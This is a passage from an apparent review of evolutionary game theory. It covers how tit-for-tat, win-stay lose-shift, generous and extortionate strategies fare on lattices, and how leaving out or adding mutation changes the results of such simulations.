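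WSLS can repair a mistake like this only if players respond to each neighbour separately. In Pereira and Martinez (2009), *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata*, every player on a line makes the same move towards all its neighbours, and switches if its total payoff is zero or less. The payoffs are S = −T and P = −R. If each player has two neighbours, a single defector among cooperators gets 2T and keeps defecting. Each of its neighbours gets R − T, which is negative, and switches to defection. The players beyond them do the same in the next round, so the disturbance spreads outwards.

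Everyone in that model follows the same rule, so no strategy can spread or disappear. Pereira and Martinez found that either most players ended up cooperating, or the share of cooperators hovered around one half while many players kept switching. Defection never took over, because defectors grouped together get negative payoffs and change their moves.

### How much forgiveness pays

TFT can also recover from mistakes if it sometimes overlooks a defection. If two players each cooperate with probability p after the other has cooperated and with probability q after the other has defected, then over a very long game they cooperate in a fraction q/(1 − p + q) of rounds. With p = 0.99, which allows for occasional slips, this fraction is 50% at q = 0.01, 91% at q = 0.1, 97% at q = 1/3 and 98% at q = 0.5, so most of the gain comes from raising q from 0.01 to 0.1.

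A strategy that forgives too often can be exploited. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects once against a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3. If the partner forgives a defection with probability q, it retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the player then gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. Occasional defection therefore raises the player's total payoff if 2 > 3(1 − q), which means q > 1/3. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that evolution in a well-mixed population led to q = 1/3, and the strategy with this value became known as generous tit-for-tat.

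The philosopher Patrick Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether the same rate would prevail on a grid. (The Grim strategy is not named after him.) He considered 121 strategies, with p and q each ranging from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of about 0.1. All games were infinitely long, so first moves did not matter.

Patrick Grim first repeated the well-mixed calculation. Strategies close to ALLD led at the start, but a slightly imperfect TFT had all but eliminated them by generation 250. More forgiving strategies then replaced it one after another, with q at 0.1, then 0.2 and finally 0.3. Before its rise, the eventual winner had fallen to less than a trillionth of its original share. A real population would need hundreds of trillions of members for even one to be using that strategy at its lowest point. The calculation has no mutation,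 but it tracks only proportions, so a strategy can recover from any share above zero, which has much the same effect as mutation.

Patrick Grim then placed all 121 strategies at random on a 100 × 100 grid, where each player copied its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had scored higher than it had. Each strategy started with about 80 players, and no new strategies could appear. The results varied with the starting arrangement, but when a forgiving strategy won, it was usually the one with q = 0.1 and sometimes the one with q = 0.2. The strategy with q = 0.3 always seemed to die out too early. Unlike in the well-mixed population, a forgiving strategy could win without a less forgiving form of TFT first eliminating the defectors.

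### Feeding new strategies into the grid

In two further sets of simulations, strategies could enter during the run. One set began with eight randomly chosen strategies. Whenever one died out, another from the list of 121 took over an eighth of the sites, scattered at random. A strategy with p = 0.99 and q between 0.4 and 0.6 almost always came to dominate the grid. A few other strategies survived in small numbers, and since none died out, no more could enter. Starting with 16 strategies, or giving newcomers only 1% of the sites, led to the same result.

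The other set avoided this deadlock by adding a cluster of six players with a random strategy in every generation. Its winners were even more consistent, with q at 0.5 or 0.6. In a typical case, the strategy with q = 0.5 held 88% of the sites shown.

Patrick Grim used these arrivals to imitate a much larger grid, where different handfuls of strategies would compete in different places and the local winners would later meet. He did not present the arrivals as mutations, but they had the same effect, because a strategy could return after it had disappeared. A very forgiving strategy is likely to die out while defectors are common, and on a closed grid it cannot return. If it can come back after the defectors have gone, it does better than its rivals, which retaliate too readily after mistakes. The difference between q = 0.1 and q = 0.5 therefore reflects which strategies were still present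 when forgiveness became advantageous.

Clustering explains why the winning rate of forgiveness could exceed one third. No single player using another strategy could invade a grid of generous tit-for-tat, but a group of four with q = 0.5 could take it over. Patrick Grim's searches suggested that the best strategy overall had q close to two thirds. More forgiving strategies earned slightly more among themselves, but small clusters of some other strategy could overrun them.

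A simple calculation for unconditional defectors gives the same figure. It assumes a straight front between forgiving players and defectors on a grid where each player has eight neighbours, and it ignores rare mistakes. A forgiving player on the front gets 3 from each of five neighbours like itself and 1 − q from each of three defectors, a total of 18 − 3q. A defector on the front gets 1 + 4q from each of three forgiving players and 1 from each of five defectors, a total of 8 + 12q. The forgiving player scores more if q is below two thirds. In a well-mixed population of forgiving players, a rare defector has the advantage once q exceeds 1/2. The calculation leaves out subtler exploiters and clusters of other shapes, so its exact agreement with the simulations may be partly luck.

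These simulations updated all players at once. Patrick Grim also tried updating a random half or quarter of the grid at a time, and forgiving strategies still seemed to do better than in a mixed population. But every strategy tested responded only to the partner's last move, which excluded WSLS because it also responds to the player's own last move.

### Win-stay, lose-shift on a lattice

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that WSLS did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation, in which players responded probabilistically instead of by fixed rules. In 1999 Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli studied probabilistic strategies on a lattice. A player's chance of cooperating could depend on both players' moves in the previous round, and new strategies could arise during the run. WSLS and more generous variants did well, and evolution was less chaotic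 than in a mixed population.

WSLS keeps returning to cooperation with a defector, so it averages only 0.5 points a round against one, while the defector averages 3. Two WSLS players each average 3 against each other if they make no mistakes and slightly less if they do. In a well-mixed population with the usual payoffs, defectors therefore have a small advantage even when they are rare.

On a lattice, this matters less. Against defectors, WSLS scores the same as a forgiving player with q = 1/2, so the front calculation applies to it too. A WSLS player on a straight front scores 16.5 and the defector opposite scores 14. The WSLS player plays most of its games against other WSLS players, where quick recovery from mistakes helps. But if T were 7 instead of 5, the defector would score 17 and have the advantage.

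### Ten thousand strategies at the start

In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) drew the two response probabilities, p and q, at random for each player on a 100 × 100 grid, so the population started with about 10,000 different strategies. Each player had four neighbours and an equal chance of starting as a cooperator or a defector. Strategies then spread or died out under a noisy copying rule, and no mutation introduced new ones.

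With R = 1 and P = 0, almost everyone eventually cooperated even at T = 2 and S = −1, a combination under which ALLC would have no chance against ALLD. Cooperation and the average values of p and q fell at first. Players with high p then formed compact clusters, which expanded until cooperators dominated the grid. By the end, p was close to 1 and q was close to 0, so the winning strategies were very nearly TFT.

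This looks like the opposite of Patrick Grim's result, in which the winning strategies forgave about half of all defections. Two differences between the models make forgiveness less valuable here. Strategies with p very close to 1 were available, and their users seldom defected against a cooperator, so there was little to forgive. Also, a forgiving strategy that died out in the early phase, when defectors were spreading, could not return. Miyaji and colleagues did not add execution errors or new strategies, so their simulations cannot separate the two explanations.

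Miyaji and colleagues also studied games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the chicken game, S is greater than P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. If T + S is also greater than 2R, two players can do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The simulated players earned more than R on average in such games, and Miyaji and colleagues describe this as a successful form of reciprocity.

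However, that success is measured against a rather low benchmark, the highest average payoff possible if players cooperate independently of one another. For T = 2 and S = 1, the best share of cooperation is 75%, which gives an average of 1.125 per game. Two players who took strict turns would each average 1.5. The simulated payoffs came close to 1.125, so the players gained only a small part of what real turn-taking could have given them.

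### Extortion

Some strategies use memory to outscore their partners rather than to maintain cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player who remembers one round can fix the relation between the two players' scores in a long game. An extortionate strategy makes its own gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection, a set multiple of the partner's gain, such as three times. The partner can raise its own score by cooperating more, but this raises the extortioner's score by a larger amount.

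An extortioner holds its surplus over P, the payoff for mutual defection, at three times its opponent's. When two extortioners meet, this can be true of both only if each scores P, so a cluster of extortioners earns no more from its internal games than a cluster of defectors. Extortion therefore lacks the main advantage that a lattice gives to TFT and WSLS.

In 2014, Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc tested an extortionate strategy against TFT, WSLS, ALLC and ALLD. When players imitated neighbours, neither extortion nor ALLC could survive, whatever the payoffs. All five strategies could coexist under a different rule if the temptation to defect was large enough. Under this rule, a player considers a randomly chosen strategy and tends to adopt it if it would earn more against the neighbours' present strategies, even if no neighbour uses it. Unlike imitation, this rule can bring back a strategy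 that has vanished from the grid, so the survival of extortion under it is not evidence about closed populations.

### Longer memories

Most of these strategies remember only one round. Lindgren and Nordahl let longer memories evolve on a lattice in 1994, and Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, derived a result for any memory length and any network. In their model, a player usually copies a neighbour, with a preference for high scorers, but sometimes adopts a random strategy from the whole set under study. This mutation, which they call exploration, is so rare that one strategy normally takes over before the next mutation occurs.

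Their measure of success is the average amount of cooperation over a very long time. In the donation game with weak selection, players cooperate more than half the time if

b/c > (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

This holds for the cases discussed here, in which τ and L are both greater than 1. The number τ depends on the network and is the value of b/c that would be needed in a one-round game. On a large lattice with this kind of copying, it is approximately the number of neighbours, k. The number L depends on the set of strategies, the length of the game and the error rate. It is the threshold for a very large well-mixed population, and a lower L is better for cooperation.

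For endless games without mistakes, L is 5 if players respond only to the partner's last move with a fixed rule. If they respond to both players' last moves, as WSLS does, it is 529/239, or about 2.2. The formula then gives these thresholds:

| Smallest b/c | One round | Partner's last move | Both players' last moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| Eight neighbours | 8 | 3.15 | 1.83 |
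| Very large well-mixed population | None | 5 | 2.21 |

Remembering two or three rounds lowers L further in long games, but short games have too little history for the extra memory to help. Mistakes can undo the benefit of repetition. For fixed rules based on the partner's last move, any error rate above zero makes L infinite in an endless game, and the threshold returns to that of the one-round game. Two TFT players then cooperate only half the time, so the set loses its best means of sustaining cooperation.

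Sun and colleagues say these findings challenge the view that longer memory brings no advantage, a view based largely on two-player contests. They also found that fixed rules generally supported more cooperation than probabilistic ones, and that when mistakes were common, responding only to the partner worked better than responding to both players. These two results seem at first to contradict the case for generous tit-for-tat and WSLS.

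But L describes a whole set of strategies, each equally likely to enter. Generous tit-for-tat can be excellent even if most other probabilistic strategies are poor. For play after the opening moves, there are 16 fixed rules based on both players' last move and 65,536 based on their last two moves each, so adding a round of memory changes nearly all the competitors as well as what each player can remember. A closed lattice that starts with a few selected long-memory strategies could give a different ranking. Sun and colleagues checked the one-round formulas by simulation on random and highly uneven networks of 50 players, with very weak selection, but did not simulate grids.

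## What leaving out mutation does to the results

Robert Axelrod called a simulation ecological if existing rules only become more or less common, and evolutionary if new rules can also arise. By this definition, most lattice models of TFT are ecological, because players can only copy their neighbours. This makes the models easier to analyse, but the results can depend on which strategies the modeller put on the grid and which happened to die out early.

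### The same tournament with and without new rules

Axelrod ran simulations with and without mutation. The one without mutation, his ecological simulation, began with equal shares of the 63 rules from the second computer tournament. Each rule's share then grew or shrank according to its average score against the current mixture. Tit-for-tat led throughout. Harrington, the only rule in the top fifteen that would defect first, gained ground for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker rules, but its score fell as they became rare, and it was gone by generation 1,000.

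In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) simulated evolution by writing each strategy as a string of 70 letters, each C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sixty-four letters gave the player's move after each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an assumed history for the first moves. A population of 20 random strings played against eight rules chosen to represent the tournament. Successful strings had more offspring, which combined parts of two parents. On average, one letter changed at random for every two offspring.

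After 50 generations, most of the evolved strategies made the same choice as TFT 95% of the time. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than TFT. These strategies defected in the first round, used the partner's response to identify its rule, exploited one of the eight rules and reached mutual cooperation with most of the others. Nobody had entered such a strategy in the tournament, so the ecological simulation could not have found it. But Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere. The eight opponents stayed in fixed proportions, whereas in an ecological simulation the exploited rule would have become rarer, as Harrington's victims did.

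### Why modellers leave mutation out

Without mutation, any change in a strategy's share comes from selection, chance and the arrangement of players. Mutation also tends to replenish rare strategies and reduce common ones, regardless of their payoffs. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (*How Mutation Alters Fitness of Cooperation in Networked Evolutionary Games*, 2017) found that mutation always worked against cooperators on networks, regardless of the network's structure or how common cooperators were. Models with only cooperators and defectors that leave out mutation may therefore overstate how well cooperation does. When TFT is also present, mutation can instead help cooperation, since it can bring back players who retaliate.

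Leaving out mutation also gives each simulation a definite end. Nakamaru and colleagues could simulate a ring 100 times and count how often TFT filled it. With mutation, no run would end on its own, and they would have had to decide how long to run each simulation and what to average.

Fixation is also easier to calculate without mutation. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) describes it as well understood and open to exact analysis with methods from statistical physics. The one-in-eight chance that a lone TFT player founds a lasting cluster at w = 0.8 is a result of this kind. It would be much harder to define if mutation could produce more TFT players elsewhere on the ring in the meantime.

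### When coexistence is only temporary

If a player always has at least a small chance of adopting any neighbour's strategy, even a less successful one, coexistence on a finite lattice always ends eventually. From any arrangement, some run of copying could spread one strategy to every site. Such a run may be extremely unlikely, but with unlimited time one will occur. The lattice is then in an absorbing state, because without mutation no other strategy can appear.

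Some copying rules are exceptions. If players copy only neighbours who earned more, a mixture of TFT and ALLC can freeze, as in the three-strategy model from 2000. Under Nowak and May's rule, which involves no chance, a finite grid must eventually freeze or repeat a cycle of patterns, and both strategies can survive in either case.

How long strategies coexist depends on the game and the population. In a well-mixed population with cyclic dominance, two of the three strategies disappear after a time roughly proportional to the number of players, according to the 2014 review by Szolnoki and colleagues. On a lattice, coexistence can last much longer. In simulation studies, "coexist" usually means that the strategies survived until the simulation ended.

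Lattice size and the starting arrangement can also determine which strategies survive long enough to affect the outcome. *Emerging solutions from the battle of defensive alliances* (2023) studied groups of species that protect one another from invaders, on grids from 400 to 3,600 sites wide. Some runs took 10,000 steps to settle and others two million. A random starting arrangement did not always show what would happen on a very large grid, so the simulations also used specially prepared arrangements. An alliance may need all its members in the same place, and in a random mixture one of them can die out before the alliance forms. A stable outcome should appear from several starting arrangements, provided each includes every competitor.

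### Losing one of three strategies

A ring of six sites is enough to show what an accidental extinction can do. Suppose that TFT players pay a small monitoring cost, so that ALLC displaces TFT, TFT displaces ALLD, and ALLD displaces ALLC. Each strategy starts with two adjacent sites. At each step, one of the three boundaries, chosen at random, moves by one site in favour of the stronger strategy. Suppose that TFT happens to advance twice in a row:

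| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | TFT | TFT | ALLD | ALLD | ALLC | ALLC |
| After one step | TFT | TFT | TFT | ALLD | ALLC | ALLC |
| After two steps | TFT | TFT | TFT | TFT | ALLC | ALLC |

TFT now holds four of the six sites, but it has eliminated the only strategy that could displace ALLC. Because the sites form a ring, ALLC borders TFT on both sides and advances at each boundary until it holds every site.

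The other two cases work in the same way:

| Lost first | Remaining contest | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | ALLC displaces TFT | ALLC |
| TFT | ALLD displaces ALLC | ALLD |
| ALLC | TFT displaces ALLD | TFT |

Once one strategy dies out, the winner is always the strategy it used to displace. Since the three boundaries are equally likely to move, each strategy wins a third of the time. The same game from the same start can therefore end in universal defection or universal cooperation, so a single run is poor evidence about which strategy is best.

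On this ring, the first extinction happens after four steps on average. Extinction is also inevitable on larger rings, but it takes longer. If a ring of N sites starts with three equal blocks, the first extinction takes N²/9 steps on average, or 40,000 steps for 600 sites.

*Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) shows that when competitors displace one another at different speeds, the "weakest", the one that displaces its victim most slowly, almost always survives in large populations. The average shares in a well-mixed population suggest why. If TFT displaces ALLD at half the speed of the other two replacements, the balance point is 40% TFT, 40% ALLD and 20% ALLC. ALLC is the rarest, so it is the most likely to disappear by chance. TFT then wins, because only ALLC could displace it.

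This pattern does not extend to every larger set of strategies. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2020), in *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model*, simulated four species on a lattice and found no systematic difference in performance between weak and strong ones. The chance that a single species survived depended on lattice size, the starting conditions and how the first extinction changed competition among the remaining species.

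### Extinction among 25 million players

Strategies can die out by accident even in very large populations. In a 2009 study of TFT, ALLC and ALLD by Szolnoki and colleagues, this happened in networks of up to 25 million players. The risk is greatest during the largest oscillations, when each strategy becomes extremely rare in turn. If a strategy's share halves at every step, increasing the population from 160,000 to 25 million delays its extinction by only about seven steps.

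Szolnoki and colleagues therefore added a little mutation. After every step, in which each player had one chance on average to pass on its strategy, they randomly changed the strategies of one in 100,000 players, or about 250 in a population of 25 million and one or two in their smallest grid of 400 × 400. They report that these mutations did not move the boundaries between outcomes and served only to keep the computations manageable.

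The mutation made a finite population behave more like an infinite one, where a strategy can become very rare without disappearing. That is reasonable for studying the game in very large populations. But in a group of a few hundred, accidental extinction is part of the dynamics, and a model that keeps restoring lost strategies would leave out its effects.

### Cooperation without retaliation

Once the defectors have gone, TFT and ALLC earn the same unless TFT has a monitoring cost, so noisy copying makes their shares drift at random. The chance that ALLC eventually fills the lattice equals its share when the last defector disappeared. The simulation shows complete cooperation whichever strategy takes over.

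The difference between TFT and ALLC would matter if a defector arrived. With the usual payoffs, w = 0.8 and a grid with four neighbours per player, a lone defector among TFT players scores 36, while each of its neighbours scores 49. If one of the four neighbours plays ALLC instead, the defector scores 52, more than any of them. Two adjacent defectors surrounded by TFT score only 32 each, so defection needs more ALLC players nearby to keep spreading. On a grid filled with ALLC, there are always more nearby. Without mutation, no defector arrives, so the results never show that ALLC is vulnerable to defection.

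In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulated a well-mixed population of 20 players with a mutation probability of 1 in 1,000, which allowed defectors to return. For much of the time, only TFT and ALLC were present. When drift made ALLC common enough, defectors invaded, and cooperation then depended on how easily TFT could spread again. With the usual payoffs and w = 0.8, a rare defector in a large well-mixed population has the advantage once ALLC exceeds 37.5%.

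### From fixation to long-run averages

Results from models without mutation can help predict what happens when mutation is rare. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, considered populations in which copying always ends with everyone using the same strategy. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The population then has a single strategy nearly all the time, and changes over the long run by switching from one strategy to another.

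The chance of a jump from strategy A to strategy B is the chance that a B player appears by mutation, multiplied by the probability that a single B player then takes over. The second factor is the fixation probability from the model without mutation. With K strategies, these numbers form a K × K table of jump probabilities, from which standard methods give the share of time that the population spends at each strategy. For TFT and ALLD with equal mutation rates, the share of time at TFT is

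F(TFT)/(F(TFT) + F(ALLD)),

where F is the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population of the other strategy.

This method also covers local interaction, so it applies to the ring in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*. For N players with the payoffs and death rates of that model, the ratio F(TFT)/F(ALLD) works out as

exp[(N − 2)(w − 0.6) − 2(1 − w)].

The resulting shares of time at TFT are:

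| Continuation probability | Ring of 20 | Ring of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.59 | 27% | 0.3% |
| w = 0.60 | 31% | 31% |
| w = 0.61 | 35% | 98.5% |
| w = 0.70 | 77% | Almost 100% |

On the large ring, the long-run average changes abruptly at w = 0.6, the threshold in the model without mutation. On the small ring, it changes gradually. At w = 0.6, neither strategy has an advantage at the edge of a cluster, but a lone defector scores 13 and a lone TFT player only 3, so the population spends more time at ALLD. The starting mix no longer matters, because mutation eventually moves the population out of either state.

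Population size can matter even more with three strategies. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, each strategy is stable against the other two, and two players using the same strategy each earn 1, 2.5 or 4, depending on the strategy. A well-mixed population of 10 spends 72% of its time at the strategy that earns 1 against itself and 22% at the one that earns 4. A population of 50 spends 92% of its time at the strategy that earns 4.

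Unequal mutation rates can also change the ranking. When Fudenberg and Imhof made players of the middle strategy 100 times less likely to mutate, its share of time rose from 6% to 87% in the population of 10 but stayed below 1% in the population of 50. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) extended the theorem to a wider range of copying processes.

### How rare is rare enough

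The rare-mutation method works only if one contest usually finishes before the next mutation. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) measured its error for two strategies in a well-mixed population of N players. They compared the exact share of time the population spends at each possible composition with the share the method predicts, and took half the sum of the absolute differences.

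For most games, the approximation is good if the mutation probability per update is well below 1/(N ln N) in a population of N players. That threshold is about 1 in 3,100 for 500 players and 1 in 92,000 for 10,000. The number of updates a successful newcomer needs to take over also grows in proportion to N ln N.

The condition is far stricter if the best reply to each strategy is the other one, as in the chicken game. Selection then maintains a mixture of the two, and the time until one disappears by chance grows exponentially with the population size, N. The mutation probability must be below about e^(−N)/√N, which for 100 players is roughly 4 in 10⁴⁵, lower than any realistic mutation rate.

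Limits on the mutation rate also become stricter when players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, and each role has its own population. According to *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015), the highest permitted rate then falls with the square of the population size. With two roles, 1,500 players in each and a tolerance of 5%, that rate is about 1 in 90 million.

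TFT against ALLD meets the milder condition in a well-mixed population, because either both strategies are stable when common or ALLD has the advantage at every frequency. A lattice can complicate this, since local interaction sometimes maintains mixtures that would not last otherwise. The rare-mutation calculation would clearly mislead for the three-strategy model from 2009, because it assumes that the lattice is almost always uniform, whereas TFT, ALLC and ALLD can coexist there for a very long time. Even by the milder standard, the mutation rate that Szolnoki and colleagues used was about 19 times too high on their smallest grid.

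Frequent mutation can change which strategy is most common. Antal, Traulsen and Ohtsuki (2008), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, studied well-mixed populations under weak selection. They found one condition for a strategy to be more common than average when mutation is rare and another when it is frequent. At intermediate rates, the condition is a weighted combination of the two.

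With rare mutation, contests involve two strategies at a time, so each strategy's advantage over each rival counts. With frequent mutation, all strategies are about equally common, so what counts is the average payoff against an equal mixture. With the usual payoffs and w = 0.95, or 20 rounds on average, the two measures are:

| | Total advantage in pairwise contests | Average payoff against all three |
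|---|---|---|
| TFT | 35 | 46.3 |
| ALLD | 25 | 48 |
| ALLC | −60 | 40 |

The first column shows how much more the strategy earns than a rival when each meets one partner of each type, added up over all rivals. TFT is the most common strategy when mutation is rare, and ALLD is when mutation is frequent. Frequent mutation keeps supplying ALLC players for defectors to exploit.

### Choosing the strategies at the start

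The modeller must decide which strategies to include in both the rare-mutation method and a closed lattice. García and Traulsen argue that modellers often pick these strategies by hand, and that a model's conclusions can change with the strategies included. They propose three principles, the first of which is to include all strategies of equal complexity.

The familiar set of TFT, ALLC and ALLD fails this test. All three consist of an opening move and a fixed response to each of the partner's two possible previous moves. Eight strategies have this form, and the set leaves out five of them, including one that cooperates once and then always defects. Leaving these out favours cooperation even before selection acts. If each strategy were equally likely to fill the population, players would cooperate two thirds of the time with the three strategies but only half the time with all eight.

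García and Traulsen simulated the trio and the larger sets in well-mixed populations, and the simulations with only the trio overestimated cooperation. The overestimate was modest but noticeable, and reciprocity still evolved with the complete set. The strategy that cooperates once and then defects could be about as common as ALLD. García and Traulsen accept the use of three strategies but want modellers to check the results against an unbiased set. Kirchkamp's full set of two-state automata comes close to being such a set for lattices.

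The second principle is to specify how the players interact, since this determines which strategies make sense. García and Traulsen's example is a group project that people can join or avoid, where some participants give up some of their own payoff to punish others. If only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished, there are four strategies and the model predicts a high level of cooperation. Allowing any participant to punish any other gives nine strategies and much the same result under strong selection. If people who stay out of the project can also punish and be punished, there are 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. Which set is appropriate depends on whether people outside the project can observe what happens inside it. On a lattice, a similar question is whether players can respond to each neighbour separately, which TFT requires.

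García and Traulsen's remaining principle is to connect the model to established facts about behaviour. Their example is models in which people help others according to reputation. These models often give everyone the same rule for judging reputations, and some of these rules support much cooperation. But in experiments, people judge by different rules. When a model lets players adopt any of 16 rules along with one of four ways of acting on reputations, it has 64 strategies instead of four, and cooperation collapses.

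These examples come from models in which mutation can keep reintroducing every strategy in the set. Without mutation, starting with a complete set protects less against bias, because some strategies may disappear before the conditions that suit them arise, as the more forgiving ones did in Patrick Grim's simulations. A complete set may also be too large for the lattice. There are 65,536 fixed rules with a two-round memory, but a 100 × 100 grid has only 10,000 sites.

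## What happens when new strategies can appear

On a closed lattice, TFT players who have driven out the last defector never meet another one. Mutation can bring defectors back, so a population can lose cooperation that looked permanent in a model without mutation.

### Always cooperate as a stepping stone

In a large well-mixed population of TFT players with the usual payoffs and w = 0.8, a new defector earns less than the others and soon disappears. A new ALLC player earns the same as everyone else, so ALLC spreads or vanishes by chance. But a defector earns 25 from an ALLC player, so once ALLC exceeds 37.5% of the population, a new defector earns more than the rest.

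García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this route an indirect invasion. ALLD cannot invade TFT directly, but it can once a neutral mutant, one that earns exactly as much as TFT, has become common enough.

A successful invasion need not end in a takeover. A defector exploits an ALLC player in every round but a TFT player only in the first, so ALLC shrinks faster than TFT as the defectors spread. The standard equations for a very large population, in which each strategy grows according to its average payoff, give three outcomes:

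| Share of ALLC when a few defectors arrive | What happens to the defectors |
|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | They decline immediately |
| Between 37.5% and 75% | They spread for a time and then die out |
| Above 75% | They take over |

If ALLC and TFT each start with half the population, defectors peak at about 14% and then disappear. ALLC's share falls to about 23%, which makes the population more resistant to defectors. Defectors take over only if drift has already removed most of the TFT players.

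In a population of 100, ALLC has about a 1 in 38 chance of drifting from one player to the level at which defectors can spread, and a 1 in 75 chance of reaching 75% of the population. Most ALLC mutants therefore die out before defectors can spread, but mutation keeps producing them, and nothing selects against them while defectors are absent.

Execution errors break the exact tie between TFT and ALLC in ALLC's favor, because TFT players retaliate after one another's mistakes and ALLC players do not. WSLS is better protected against ALLC, because a WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC player gets T, keeps defecting, and so earns more than the ALLC player. This may be one reason why WSLS did well when Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli let new strategies arise on a lattice.

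### The same invasion on a grid

On a grid, ALLC players build up in patches, and a defector's success depends on the patch it appears in. Suppose every player has four neighbours and a defector appears inside a patch of ALLC surrounded by TFT. It scores 100, while each of its ALLC neighbours scores 45, so defection spreads quickly through the patch.

At the edge of the patch, a defector with three ALLC neighbours and one TFT neighbour scores 84. The TFT player scores 49 and may lose its site. But a defector that takes the site has three TFT neighbours and one defector neighbour, so it scores 32, less than the TFT players around it. When no ALLC players remain in the patch, a defector on a straight edge scores 24 and the TFT player opposite scores 49. TFT players then replace the defectors from all sides of the patch inward.

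On the grid, an invasion that could take over a whole mixed population therefore stays local if enough TFT players surround the patch. Containment is less reliable where the edges are ragged, because a TFT player with only one TFT neighbour scores 27 and can lose to a defector. Very large patches are also dangerous, since defectors can exploit them for a long time and may reach other patches.

If mutation produces defectors often enough, they destroy ALLC patches while the patches are small, as they did in the three-strategy simulations by Szabó's group when players could change strategy at random. On a 100 × 100 grid with a mutation probability of 1 in 1,000 per update, about ten players mutate in the time it takes each player to update once on average.

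### No strategy is safe from every path

Defection has a similar weakness. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In a population of ALLD it always defects and earns what ALLD earns, so its share can drift upwards. A TFT newcomer paired with it alternates between cooperating and defecting and earns about 11.1 at w = 0.8, while two defectors earn 5 each. Once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 14% of the population, TFT can spread.

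García and van Veelen report that such a path leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the game is long enough and any strategy can arise. Cooperation and defection should therefore replace each other indefinitely. They argue that the complexity of the strategies has only a limited effect on this cycling, and that how mutation introduces new strategies matters more to the level of cooperation.

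Short simulations can miss the cycles in which cooperation emerges and then collapses. Axelrod's 1987 simulations ran for 50 to 150 generations. David Fogel later evolved automata for up to 1,000 generations and found that cooperation emerged, but García and van Veelen consider those runs too short to test whether it would also collapse.

The outcome also depends on which mutations are possible. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) wrote each strategy as three letters, for its first move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. TFT is CCD, ALLC is CCC, suspicious tit-for-tat is DCD and ALLD is DDD. They compared a model where any of the eight strategies could mutate into any other with one where each mutation changed a single letter.

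With unrestricted mutation, TFT was the most common strategy unless selection was very strong. With single-letter mutation, ALLD became more common than TFT at much weaker selection. ALLD cannot mutate directly into TFT because they differ by two letters, but TFT can still mutate into ALLC, which differs by one. Mutation was rare in both versions, so the difference came from which mutations were possible. Changing a habit one part at a time may well be more realistic than choosing a new strategy at random, but it supports less cooperation in this model.

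### Strategies that can grow

The eight-strategy model still has a fixed list of strategies. Kristian Lindgren removed this limit in 1991 by letting memory evolve. A strategy in his model was a string of moves, one for each history the player could remember. A point mutation changed one move in the string. A duplication repeated the whole string, so that the player remembered one more move but behaved as before. A split mutation discarded half the string and shortened the memory.

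Duplication creates the kind of neutral mutants that make indirect invasions possible. A TFT player needs only two entries, one for each possible last move by its partner. After duplication it has four entries, because it also remembers its own last move, but it still plays TFT. Changing the two entries for rounds in which it defected turns it into WSLS. García and van Veelen note that Lindgren's populations, with memories up to five moves long and occasional mistakes, also went through cycles of cooperation and defection, in runs of up to 90,000 generations.

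Lindgren and Nordahl (1994), in *Evolutionary dynamics of spatial games*, extended this work to a lattice. A later survey of such models, *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models* (1997), describes the effect of space in an especially difficult case, a game whose length both players know. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so players do best to defect in it. Cooperating in the round before is then pointless too, and so on back to the first round. Universal defection is therefore the only equilibrium, but evolving populations usually did not end up there in spatial models.

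A short calculation suggests that whatever allows unconditional cooperators to survive on a lattice can also stop players from defecting earlier and earlier. Suppose some players in a ten-round game cooperate with each other through round 9, while their rivals stop after round 8. The two types earn the same in every round except the ninth, where they play an ordinary one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S. Each further step towards universal defection is another one-round game of this kind.

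*Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* evolved probabilistic strategies on a 32 × 32 grid with the usual payoffs. Each player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Players made one move against each of their eight neighbours per update, for 500,000 updates. After every update, a fixed proportion of players died at random and the offspring of neighbours filled their sites, with higher-scoring neighbours more likely to reproduce.

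The replacement rate determines how long games last. If 1% of players are replaced at each update, two neighbours both survive an update about 98% of the time, so their game lasts about 50 rounds on average. Whether the population evolved towards cooperation or defection depended on this rate, the mutation rate and how much players could remember. All three affect how well a player can predict its neighbour's next move, and reciprocity helps little against a neighbour who is unpredictable or will soon be replaced.

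### A little assortment

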